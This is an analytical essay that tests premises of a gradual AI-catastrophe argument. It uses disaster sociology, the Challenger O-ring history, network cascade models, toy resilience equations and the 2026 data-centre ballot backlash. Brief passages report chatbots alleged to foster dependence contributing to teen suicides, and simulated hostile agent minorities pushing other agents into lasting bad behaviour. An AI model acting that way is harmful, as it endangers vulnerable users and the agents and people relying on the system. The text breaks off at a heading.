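In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner called the years before a disaster the incubation period. During this time, nobody notices or understands events that conflict with what people believe about the danger. Then a precipitating event exposes the whole problem at once. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, lists his reasons why people miss the warnings. Officials may hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one. Safety rules may be out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Powerful groups also have the most say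 over what counts as a hazard.

Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster was relatively unimportant because so much had already gone wrong. This is close to Kasirzadeh's idea that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society.

Turner's theory is much older than modern AI, but it fits the Dutch benefits scandal well. Fraud was the decoy, the parents were the outsiders, and four advisory bodies warned the government years before it resigned. Applied to AI in general, the theory predicts that the most dangerous harms will be ones that people miss or misread, because Turner's incubation period includes only such events. A bias that newspapers write about every week wouldn't count. A better candidate would be a pattern spread across a hospital's error log, a bank's complaints and a court's backlog that goes unnoticed because nobody has read the three together.

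In the last stage of Turner's model, people hold an inquiry, change their beliefs and write new rules. This balancing feedback begins only after the disaster. It can make the next coal tip safer, but it wouldn't help after a collapse from which society couldn't recover.

### Challenger, launch by launch

People can also see a danger clearly and gradually stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

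The space shuttle's booster rockets were made of stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty shielded them from the heat. Nobody expected burning gas to touch either ring, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. But a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened the joints slightly instead of closing them. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, recommended a redesign. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not think the problem was serious, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the joint largely unchanged.

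In December 1982, NASA formally accepted that the backup ring might not work, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, but a senior official waived the requirement the following March, about a week before the next launch. Many managers went on believing that the backup would nearly always hold.

What happened on the flights helps to explain their confidence:

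| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a primary ring. | They blamed holes in the putty. The top-level review before the next launch did not hear about the damage. |
| 10th, February 1984 | Primary rings in two joints were damaged. | They calculated that gas could remove at most 2.3 mm, and a ring missing 2.4 mm had passed a laboratory test. |
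| 11th and 12th, April and August 1984 | There was more damage, but less than on the 2nd flight. | They had already accepted that some erosion was possible. |
| 13th and 14th, October and November 1984 | There was no damage. | Flights continued. |
| 15th, January 1985, after record cold | Gas had passed the primary rings in several joints, and heat had reached a backup ring. | They considered the condition undesirable but acceptable, and such cold unlikely to return. |
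| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring had failed, and gas had eaten into its backup. | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint in July, but the shuttle flew six more times before Challenger's last launch. |

The O-rings showed signs of heat or damage on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15. Part of the reason was probably a safety check that NASA changed in early 1984, when it began using higher air pressure to test the joints for leaks. The air seems to have blown holes in the putty.

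The launch constraint shows that officials were still aware of the problem. The Presidential Commission found that they had known since 1982 that a failure of the joint could kill the crew. But each time the damage got worse, they accepted more of it as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, compares this growing range of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

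Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the pattern was hard to see at the time. The signals were mixed, because flights with damage were followed by flights without any. Some were weak, like the damage after the cold spell, which seemed to be a freak event. Eventually they became routine, and burn marks on a ring came to mean that the joint was behaving as expected. NASA stopped flying for obviously dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time to investigate ambiguous ones properly. Senior officials couldn't easily correct the mistake because they relied on the project teams' own analysis.

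On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the 15th flight. A NASA manager asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers that night. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

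Graves, later chief engineer for the shuttle's boosters, points out in *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020) that five of the six joints between the booster segments worked in the cold. If the sixth had worked too, engineers would have had six new examples of joints that sealed in freezing weather, and the next cold launch would have been easier to approve.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift inside AI companies. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one, which may be much more capable. The paper covers how laboratories judge the safety of their own systems, not discrimination or surveillance.

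Vaughan's theory has to be stretched to cover social harms. Suppose a welfare agency discovers that its software wrongly accuses 2% of families. It might suspend the software. But if the agency keeps using it and nothing dramatic follows, 2% becomes the expected rate, and a rise to 3% the next year looks small, even though the agency knows exactly how many people it is harming. The theory therefore suggests that publishing figures on AI harm is not enough to prompt action if the people who read them also decide what is normal.

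Very few people outside NASA and Thiokol could have inspected an O-ring, but when an agency wrongly accuses families, they know at once and can go to a journalist or a court.

### Small failures that combine

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, is more about surprise than habit. The book grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and the instruments gave operators confusing and partly contradictory readings.

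Perrow found that most accidents in risky systems came from one major, preventable failure, but a substantial minority came from two or more small failures that interacted unexpectedly. Such interactions are most likely to cause accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the operators can't foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called accidents in these systems "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if they are rare.

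*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this theory to AI, arguing that giving AI a bigger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand and so will lead to more accidents of this kind. Reorganising the system doesn't easily solve the problem, because centralising it makes it simpler but ties its parts more tightly together, while splitting it up loosens those ties but makes it more complex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly adds that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular use of AI has to show what the relevant interactions are.

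By that standard, Perrow's theory fits some of Kasirzadeh's harms much better than others. Automated trading programs are tightly coupled, because one program can react to another before a person notices. Biased hiring and falling trust in newspapers are not tightly coupled, because if one makes the other worse, it does so over years, which gives people plenty of time to step in. The theory therefore supports the blackout in the MISTER scenario more than the years of decline before it. A normal accident doesn't require a decline, only small failures that happen at the same time.

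Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable is also controversial. Partly in response to it, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents (Dietterich, 2018, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). Perrow later wrote that only a few disasters are system accidents in this sense, and that the vast majority have organisational and cultural causes.

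According to *Barry Turner*, Turner also identified a weakness in the whole field. Investigators study the systems that failed and not the similar ones that didn't. If 100 organisations ignore warnings and relax their standards, and one of them has a disaster, the inquiry will find ignored warnings and relaxed standards in that one. It won't reveal that the other 99 avoided disaster despite doing the same, or corrected themselves in time. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their historical cases establish how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Turner, Perrow and Vaughan show that harm can accumulate while competent people look on, but not how likely this is, and findings about one organisation may not hold for a whole society.

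### Harm that never becomes an event

In each of these cases, an accident eventually forced people to pay attention, but some harm never produces an accident. The literary scholar Rob Nixon calls it slow violence, "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space" (quoted in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, 2022). He mainly means environmental damage to poor communities in the global South. Slow violence has no single moment that anyone could photograph, so it seldom makes the news, and those responsible rarely have to answer for it.

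*Environmental Slow AI* (2026) uses the concept to describe the environmental cost of generative AI. A user gets an answer in seconds, while the electricity use, water use and waste affect people elsewhere, including some not yet born. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of mining regions that supply materials for AI hardware, where people face polluted water and toxic substances. It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, let alone to one company. The assessment also argues that such harms can reinforce the conditions that led to them. Premise 2 depends on this claim, which the assessment presents as part of a conceptual framework and not as a measurement.

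Neither work applies the idea of slow violence to bias or manipulation, though it extends naturally to both. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly more suspicious of their neighbours, there is no incident to report and no victim who could prove the harm. If Nixon is right about how attention works, such harms could last a long time because no single event would prompt people to object.

However, slow violence can go on for generations without ending in collapse, harming people with little power while everyone else hardly notices. Nixon's concept supports the part of premise 2 about harm persisting, but it gives no reason to think the harm will spread to the whole of society.

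### What people might do about it

Jedlička has a more basic objection to gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's and the gradual disempowerment argument. He argues that in these accounts AI changes society while people mostly watch. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

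Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, but gradual scenarios include little about how people might respond. Jedlička suggests several social mechanisms that could change the course of these scenarios.

People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of redundancies may not matter much to public resistance, as long as people think it did.

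Beliefs become more powerful once people organise around them. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more organised resistance, because the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also expects a countermovement. People who work for AI companies or depend on them could become "AI-loyalists", opposed to "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or independence.

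Feelings about AI could also divide people. Jedlička cites a study in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend them as adults. But people who feel that AI is watching them or telling them what to do may turn against it out of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened.

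Countries will probably differ too. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong worker protections, the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that every society would decline in the same way. A harm that spreads unchecked in one country might meet resistance in another.

Jedlička's remaining mechanism, lock-in, partly undermines his case, because it is a reason to expect some AI harms to last. To show that politics shapes technology, he uses the example of Britain, which settled a long dispute over the width of its railway tracks with a law in 1846. But choices like that are hard to undo once everyone has built around them. A government that builds its welfare system around biased software, or its police force around mass surveillance, could be just as stuck.

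Jedlička uses historical examples to illustrate what could happen. He doesn't claim that AI will follow any of them or estimate how strong resistance would be. The Luddites had little lasting direct effect, so resistance alone is not enough to refute premise 2.

### When resistance is the shock

Jedlička proposes that people could reach a "social singularity" before the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms the world. The social singularity is the point at which people's reaction to the expected arrival of such AI becomes strong enough to change how AI develops. Ordinary protests or regulatory delays don't qualify. If the reaction stopped the technology altogether, the prediction of a technological singularity would have prevented itself from coming true. Jedlička doesn't think that resistance necessarily makes the future safer.

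Such a change could be sudden. People who resent something often keep quiet until enough others speak up, so revolutions tend to surprise even those who take part in them. Jedlička accepts that society might decline for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, until unrest breaks out, seemingly without warning. The unrest could lead to controls on AI, or it could fail and leave those in power stronger for decades.

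Jedlička therefore objects more to the smoothness of gradual scenarios than to their pessimism. In Kasirzadeh's terms, a violent conflict over AI could itself be the trigger that brings down a weakened society. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Past societies often corrected themselves in time, but that doesn't mean humanity would be as lucky with machines more intelligent than people.

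The economic historian Karl Polanyi described a similar pattern in *The Great Transformation* (1944). As free markets spread in the 19th century, people suffered from them and demanded protection. Governments passed factory laws and raised tariffs, and workers formed trade unions. Polanyi called this a "double movement" because the market's expansion and the resistance to it went on together. Much of the protection came piecemeal, from groups with different interests and no common plan.

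Polanyi was writing about markets, so the comparison with AI is only an analogy, but it supports both sides of the dispute. It suggests that large-scale resistance is normal and can greatly reduce harm. But effective factory laws took decades to arrive, and many workers didn't live to benefit from them. Polanyi also saw fascism as one response to the failure of the market economy between the wars, so a society that reacts strongly to a harm can end up with something worse.

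### The backlash of 2026

In November 2026, voters in ten US states considered 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings on large industrial projects, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports. Other trackers counted up to 45 measures.

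Many of the successful measures were milder than the bans or halts to all planned construction described in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Common versions capped a centre's electricity use at 25 megawatts or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. Some votes were only advisory, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other measures were strict, such as a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, reported in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

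Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. They won even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones. If the figure is even roughly right, it is good evidence for Jedlička's argument, because spending on that scale is one thing that might be expected to stop people from correcting a harm.

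Data centres were also an issue in campaigns for higher office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican Senate opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats who had called for a pause in construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but people can name many major factors at once. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to the Free Press Journal.

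The voters were mostly trying to repair harms other than those in Kasirzadeh's scenario. They worried about electricity bills, water, pollution, noise and the loss of farmland. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. These are real social harms, but none of the five categories in MISTER is environmental. Limiting the size of a building in Ohio does not help a family accused of fraud by an algorithm, or someone whose chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them.

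The measures could affect other harms indirectly, by making AI scarcer and more expensive. However, analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. The National Law Review finds that demand for data centres remains strong and that owners of existing ones may be able to charge higher rents. The indirect political effect may matter more, because politicians who have won votes by opposing data centres might go on to regulate surveillance or chatbots, though the ballot results don't show that they will.

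Nixon's account helps explain why data centres attracted so much anger. People can see a dispersed harm in the large building at the edge of town and in their monthly bills. Manipulation and loss of privacy have no such visible signs.

Lawsuits against chatbot companies involve harms closer to those Kasirzadeh describes. In 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offered chatbots as companions, after the death of her 14-year-old son. The following year, a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old. The parents in both cases alleged that a chatbot had encouraged an unhealthy dependence and contributed to their child's suicide. In late 2025, after further lawsuits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

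This was the right kind of repair because it addressed a machine's influence over vulnerable people. A lawsuit, however, needs a victim who can show serious harm and trace it to a particular company. Very few of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, in which a chatbot might have distorted someone's beliefs, could meet that standard. Courts can deal with the worst cases and still leave the milder, more common harm untouched. But a company may change its product for everyone to avoid the next lawsuit, which would benefit far more people than those who sued.

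### Whether repair keeps up

Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis can accept all of this. Under premise 2, people may resist, but harm grows faster than they repair it. Resistance therefore counts against the premise only if it is quick enough, lasts long enough and works through institutions that still function.

The shuttle programme illustrates the first two conditions. In July 1985, according to Graves, NASA and Thiokol ordered parts for a redesigned joint that would have been ready around mid-1986. People had found the fault, but Challenger was lost in January 1986, a few months before the new joint was due.

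After the accident, NASA improved its records, reviewed its list of critical parts and gave astronauts a role in launch decisions. Many of these changes didn't last. According to Vaughan, the new safety office never received the authority investigators had recommended, and budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had been falling off during launches for years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed".

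The third condition is the most important for Kasirzadeh's argument. A vote against data centres works only if people can find out what is being built, organise without fear, vote in a fair election and rely on officials to respect the result. Surveillance and manipulation could damage all of these, so Kasirzadeh expects a society's ability to correct itself to shrink as harms accumulate. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the people Murray and colleagues interviewed had already become afraid to organise. If mass surveillance has weakened the means of resisting by 2040, resistance to high electricity bills in 2026 is poor evidence that people will be able to resist that surveillance.

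The November votes show that these means still worked in much of the United States. Citizens identified a harm, put it on the ballot and beat a far richer opponent. This is evidence that premise 2 does not describe the country today, although the harm was a different one.

The defenders' reply is a good one, but it could make the premise impossible to disprove. Whenever people resist, a defender can answer that they were too slow, that they fixed the wrong thing, or that their institutions will be too weak next time. To avoid this, defenders would have to choose particular harms in advance, such as the number of people wrongly flagged by government software or the spread of police face recognition, and say how much repair over how many years would prove them wrong. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify such a test.

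## How a weakened society could tip into collapse

Under premises 2 and 3, harm from AI outpaces repair for decades and leaves society less resilient. Premise 4 is that such a society would collapse under a shock it could once have survived. The grid attack in the MISTER scenario is too large to test premise 4. Observed failures in systems such as banks, lakes and electricity networks provide better evidence.

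### The banks in 2008

Investors lost trillions of dollars when American technology shares fell between 2000 and 2002, but the banks survived. The first losses on risky American mortgages in 2007 were much smaller, but they led to the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

The banks' condition explains much of the difference. They had been running down their reserves for decades, as Vredenburgh describes, and some had very little money of their own. In late 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, the US central bank offered an $85 billion emergency loan to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgages. Such links between banks, insurers and other firms played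 a major role in the crisis, according to *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010).

So a fairly modest shock brought down institutions that had survived a bigger one, which is the pattern in premise 4. But the collapse did not spread to all of society. Governments and central banks could still borrow and create money, and they used that money to rescue the banks. In the MISTER scenario, politics, markets and public trust have all declined together, so nobody can mount a similar rescue.

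### Thresholds and slow recovery

Kasirzadeh's main source on thresholds is *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), which reviews sudden shifts in ecosystems, the climate, the human body and financial markets. A critical transition is a shift from one stable state to a very different one.

A stable system is like a ball in a valley that rolls back to the bottom when pushed. A slow change in conditions, such as heavier fishing or a drier climate, makes the valley shallower and brings its edge closer. The ball still sits at the bottom and nothing looks wrong, but a smaller push will now send it over the edge into the next valley. If conditions get worse still, the valley disappears and the ball rolls away without any push. Getting back can also be harder than staying. In some dry regions, for example, plants may need more rain to grow back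 on bare ground than the last patches needed to survive.

Sudden collapse can also happen without a threshold like this. A large enough shock can destroy a system that was far from any threshold. Other systems change steeply within a narrow range of conditions, but change back just as readily when conditions improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a smooth curve of this kind to illustrate how several AI dangers might combine into a steep rise in risk, and warns that nobody has fitted the curve's numbers to data.

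The valley also explains the warning sign that Scheffer and colleagues consider most important. In a shallow valley the ball rolls back slowly, so a system near a threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers can often look for this without disturbing anything themselves, since real systems receive small knocks all the time. When recovery is slow, each day's state resembles the previous day's more closely, and the effects of successive knocks pile up into larger swings. In the simplest version:

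next deviation = *a* × current deviation + new disturbance

The variance of the swings, a measure of their size, is proportional to 1 / (1 − *a*²), where *a* is the share of a deviation that remains after one period. This factor is about 1.3 if half of each deviation remains, 5.3 if 90% remains and 50 if 99% remains.

Experiments support the theory in fairly simple systems. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), laboratory populations of yeast became more vulnerable to disturbance as they approached collapse, and fluctuations in their size grew larger and lasted longer. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

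The signs can also mislead. A rare, extreme event may knock a system out of a healthy state without any signs beforehand, and other trends can produce the same signs when no threshold is near. Markets are especially hard to predict because traders who discover a pattern exploit it until it disappears. Scheffer and colleagues add that some market upheavals follow a period of unusual calm. The VIX, an index of expected swings in American share prices, was indeed very low in early 2007.

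To look for these signs in society, researchers would need a long record of repeated measurements, such as how quickly trust in the courts recovers after each scandal. They would also have to separate AI's influence from that of everything else that changed over the same period.

### Failures that cross between networks

A shock can do more damage if systems depend on one another. On 28 September 2003, much of Italy lost electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) describes how power stations shut down and disabled parts of the communication network that helped control them, which caused more power stations to fail.

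Their model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of computers. Every station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. The cascade then goes as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. The computers that need them fail too.
3. Without those computers, others lose their connection to the main computer network, and the model counts them as failed.
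4. The stations that need any of the failed computers also fail, which cuts off more stations, and so on until nothing else fails.

A single, randomly connected network falls apart when the share of its parts that survive the first failures drops below 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links each station or computer has within its own network. For two interdependent networks, the limit is 2.4554/*k*. With an average of four links, a single network can lose 75% of its parts before it falls apart, but the pair can lose only about 39%.

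The pair also fails more abruptly than a single network. Just short of the limit, about 31% of the parts still work after the cascade ends, and just beyond it, none do. A single network that lost the same 39% would still have about 54% of its parts working. In simulations close to the limit, the working share stayed fairly steady through many rounds of failure and then suddenly dropped to zero.

The model starts with one large shock, but its formula can also represent gradual weakening. If companies remove spare connections to save money, and the average falls from four links to three, the pair can survive a loss of only about 18%. A shock that disabled a quarter of the power stations would then destroy a system that could once have withstood it.

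Havlin and colleagues describe simulations of two networks that broke down abruptly when 80% of the parts in each depended on the other, but gradually when only 10% did. A society could therefore become more resilient without making failures rarer, for instance by buying generators for its most important computers so that fewer of them depend on the power grid.

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, parts fail only when they lose a partner or a connection, yet Kasirzadeh cites the work as showing how local failures overload other components. In a real grid, when a line fails, electricity takes other routes and can overload them, while operators and control systems try to contain the damage.

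These details can reverse the result. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues argue in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) that simple models leave out the benefits of connections, such as intelligent control during a cascade. In their more realistic model of a power grid linked to a communication system, stronger links made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applied a cascade model to Italy's real network and found that parts of it were very vulnerable but that the whole was robust against total failure. Electricity returned across Italy within a day of the 2003 blackout.

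The network models suit failures of infrastructure better than losses of public trust. A hospital without electricity or a bank without computers can stop working within hours, but a court keeps operating when people stop trusting newspapers. A cascade through public trust would need a different model, in which one institution makes another work worse instead of shutting it down.

### Two toy models

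Two small models can show what premise 4 assumes and how much depends on the details. All their numbers are invented, and neither model is a forecast.

In both, *R* is society's resilience, from 0 for none to 1 for full health. Harms remove an amount *h* every year, and *r* is the strength of repair. In Model A, repair restores a fixed share of whatever resilience society has lost:

yearly change in *R* = *r* × (1 − *R*) − *h*

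Resilience stops changing when repair equals harm, at *R* = 1 − *h*/*r*. If *r* is 0.10, resilience settles at 0.8 when *h* is 0.02 and at 0.4 when *h* triples to 0.06.

Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal shock is exp(−10*R*), which falls quickly as resilience rises. This is the chance that a severe shock occurs and society fails to survive it, or *s* × *c* in the earlier arithmetic. At a resilience of 0.8, it is about 0.03% a year, or about 1.7% over 50 years. At 0.4, it is about 1.8% a year, or about 60% over 50 years. Tripling the harm therefore makes a catastrophe within 50 years about 36 times as likely.

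Most of that increase comes from the exponential formula. If the yearly risk were proportional to the resilience society had lost, tripling the harm would only triple the yearly risk. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

Repair matters as much as harm in Model A. If people responded to the extra harm by tripling their repair efforts, resilience would stay at 0.8. The public backlash that Jedlička expects would appear in the model as an increase in repair. Model A also has no point of no return, so resilience climbs back to 0.8 if harm falls back to 0.02.

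Model B changes one thing. Repair now weakens as resilience falls, because the courts, newspapers and public agencies that do the repairing are part of what has been damaged:

yearly change in *R* = *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*) − *h*

This is close to Kasirzadeh's idea that a society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. It also resembles the harvested populations that Scheffer and colleagues use as an example, where a stock of fish can replace what people catch only if enough fish remain. With *r* at 0.20, the results are:

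| Yearly harm (*h*) | Level at which resilience settles | Level below which it does not recover | Time to regain half of a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 4.5 years |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 8 years |
| 0.049 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 25 years |
| Above 0.05 | None | Every level | No recovery |

The second and third rows illustrate premise 4. If a war or a pandemic suddenly cuts society's resilience by 0.2 when yearly harm is 0.04, resilience falls to 0.52, well above the danger level, and society recovers. When yearly harm is 0.049, the same shock leaves resilience at 0.37, which is too low, and society declines until nothing is left. Recovery from small losses also becomes much slower near the threshold, as Scheffer and colleagues would expect.

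The most worrying feature of Model B is that the decline slows before it speeds up, so somebody plotting the figures might conclude that society was adapting. Suppose that harm rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and stays there. Resilience falls from 0.72 to 0.50 in about 18 years, while the yearly loss shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01. The decline then speeds up again, and resilience reaches 0.28 after about 35 years and zero eight years later. If harm went back to 0.04 after 18 years, society would recover fully, but after 36 years the same reduction would come too late.

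Both models represent society's resilience as one quantity, but a society has many separate strengths, such as trained grid operators, spare hospital beds, sound public finances and trusted officials. In 2008 the banks had become fragile, but governments could still rescue them. A single number doesn't show when one strength can make up for a weakness elsewhere, or when an essential service is close to failing despite a respectable average.

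Another assumption in the models is that every harm reduces resilience. A wrongly accused family suffers a grave injustice, but it is unclear how much that reduces a country's ability to get through a blackout. Some harms even lead people to prepare better, as when a company improves its security after a small cyberattack. If enough harms worked like this, *h* would be far smaller than an estimate based on a simple count of AI incidents.

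### What simulations of AI have found

No published simulation appears to follow Kasirzadeh's whole path from bias and manipulation to a general collapse. The closest ones each cover only one kind of loss or one kind of system.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated what happens to human skill when people delegate work to AI. Let *H* be skill and *D* the share of work delegated, both between 0 and 1. Then:

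rate of change in *H* = *α* × (*H* + 0.01) × (1 − *H*) × (1 − *D*) − *β* × *H* × *D*

The first part is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the second is forgetting. As in Model B, recovery is very slow when skill is near zero because people have little left to build on. A second equation makes people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

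Park and colleagues then varied the ability of AI relative to human experts. When AI was below 80% of expert level, people kept more than 0.80 of their skill in the long run. They kept 0.59 when AI reached 85%, 0.16 at 90% and less than 0.05 at 95%. A modest improvement in AI could therefore cause a sudden loss of human ability.

The evidence for this cliff is much weaker than the evidence for decline. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to four earlier findings, including one in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. Each fit used only one measurement, so the model was almost certain to match it. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. The match was close, but the technology in that test was internet access, and the period ended just as chatbots were becoming popular.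 Scores may have fallen for many other reasons.

Park and colleagues compare AI and human scores on professional exams and similar tests. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 86% of expert level in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 96% two years later. If their model of skill loss is right, people who delegate freely to such systems are already heading for an almost complete loss of the skills involved. The measured losses they cite are mostly between 17% and 38%, which could be the start of that collapse or a smaller decline that will level off.

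In one simulation, people ended up with 2.7 times as much skill when the AI failed periodically, because they had to practise. This result conflicts with the assumption that every disruption weakens society. Small failures could therefore prepare people for large ones, as long as the small ones did not cause too much damage.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model of people's capacity to adapt. Capacity can settle at a high level or at zero, with a threshold in between. More use of AI lowers the high level and raises the threshold, just as more harm does in Model B. In the model, a threshold arises if learning builds on itself, but the paper does not establish that real learning works this way.

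Other researchers have studied groups of AI agents, which can fail much faster than human societies. To study when a whole group collapses, *WolfSociety* (2026) simulates financial societies of these agents, varying the number of agents and the proportion that are harmful. It cites related work in which a hostile minority pushed other agents past a tipping point into lasting bad behaviour.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the flash crash of May 2010 as a real case of reinforcing feedback among machines. Trading programs reacted to one another in an unexpected loop, and American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall, and prices soon regained most of their losses. Safeguards built in advance can therefore act quickly enough to help stop such a loop.

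*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden failures, such as a blackout in a power grid run by AI, from slow erosion, such as political polarisation through social media. It explores the risks with scenarios instead of simulations, and does not calculate whether slow erosion makes sudden failures worse, which is the calculation premise 4 needs.

### Whether societies have thresholds at all

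There are some reasons to expect tipping points in societies. People's opinions depend partly on what others around them think, and Scheffer and colleagues point out that systems of many connected units can shift together under gradual pressure. Revolutions, which Jedlička uses as an example of sudden change, seem to fit this pattern. A later review, *Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), discusses structural features that may give both ecosystems and financial markets tipping points.

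But none of this evidence comes from testing a whole society. Ecologists can find a threshold by comparing many lakes and watching the same kind of shift repeatedly. Scheffer and colleagues contrast such cases with the climate, where there is only one system to study. A connected global society is also a single system, and, as Jedlička stresses, the people in it can notice a trend and change it.

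*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a failure in one part of society spreads to others only if the connections between them carry it and the barriers fail to stop it. Alternative suppliers, technical experts and emergency services can all keep a local failure from spreading.

Premise 4 could be true even if societies have no thresholds. Model A has none, yet its catastrophic risk rises steeply as resilience declines. In one sense the premise is almost true by definition, since a society with less capacity to absorb shocks will fail under smaller ones. The open question is how much AI harms would lower resilience. If they lowered it only slightly, only a narrow range of additional shocks would become fatal, and society might never face one. No study has yet measured how much resilience any country has lost to AI.

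## Whether the collapse would be permanent

Premise 5 is that society would never recover. Without it, the argument describes a terrible event but not an existential one. Kasirzadeh anticipates the obvious objection that many civilisations have collapsed and humanity is still here.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. COVID-19, for instance, began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and everyday life worldwide. A collapse today could spread the same way.

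Global connections explain why a collapse would be worldwide, but not why it would last. The world economy was growing again a year after COVID-19 spread. A collapse would also cut many of the connections that had spread it. If trade, travel and electricity stopped, an epidemic or shortage in one community would spread less easily to others.

Interconnection could make recovery harder in a way that Kasirzadeh doesn't mention. Past collapses were regional, so people could often move to a working society elsewhere, trade with it or copy it. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived for about another thousand years. After a global collapse, survivors might have to rebuild without such a neighbour.

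### Cahokia and Rome

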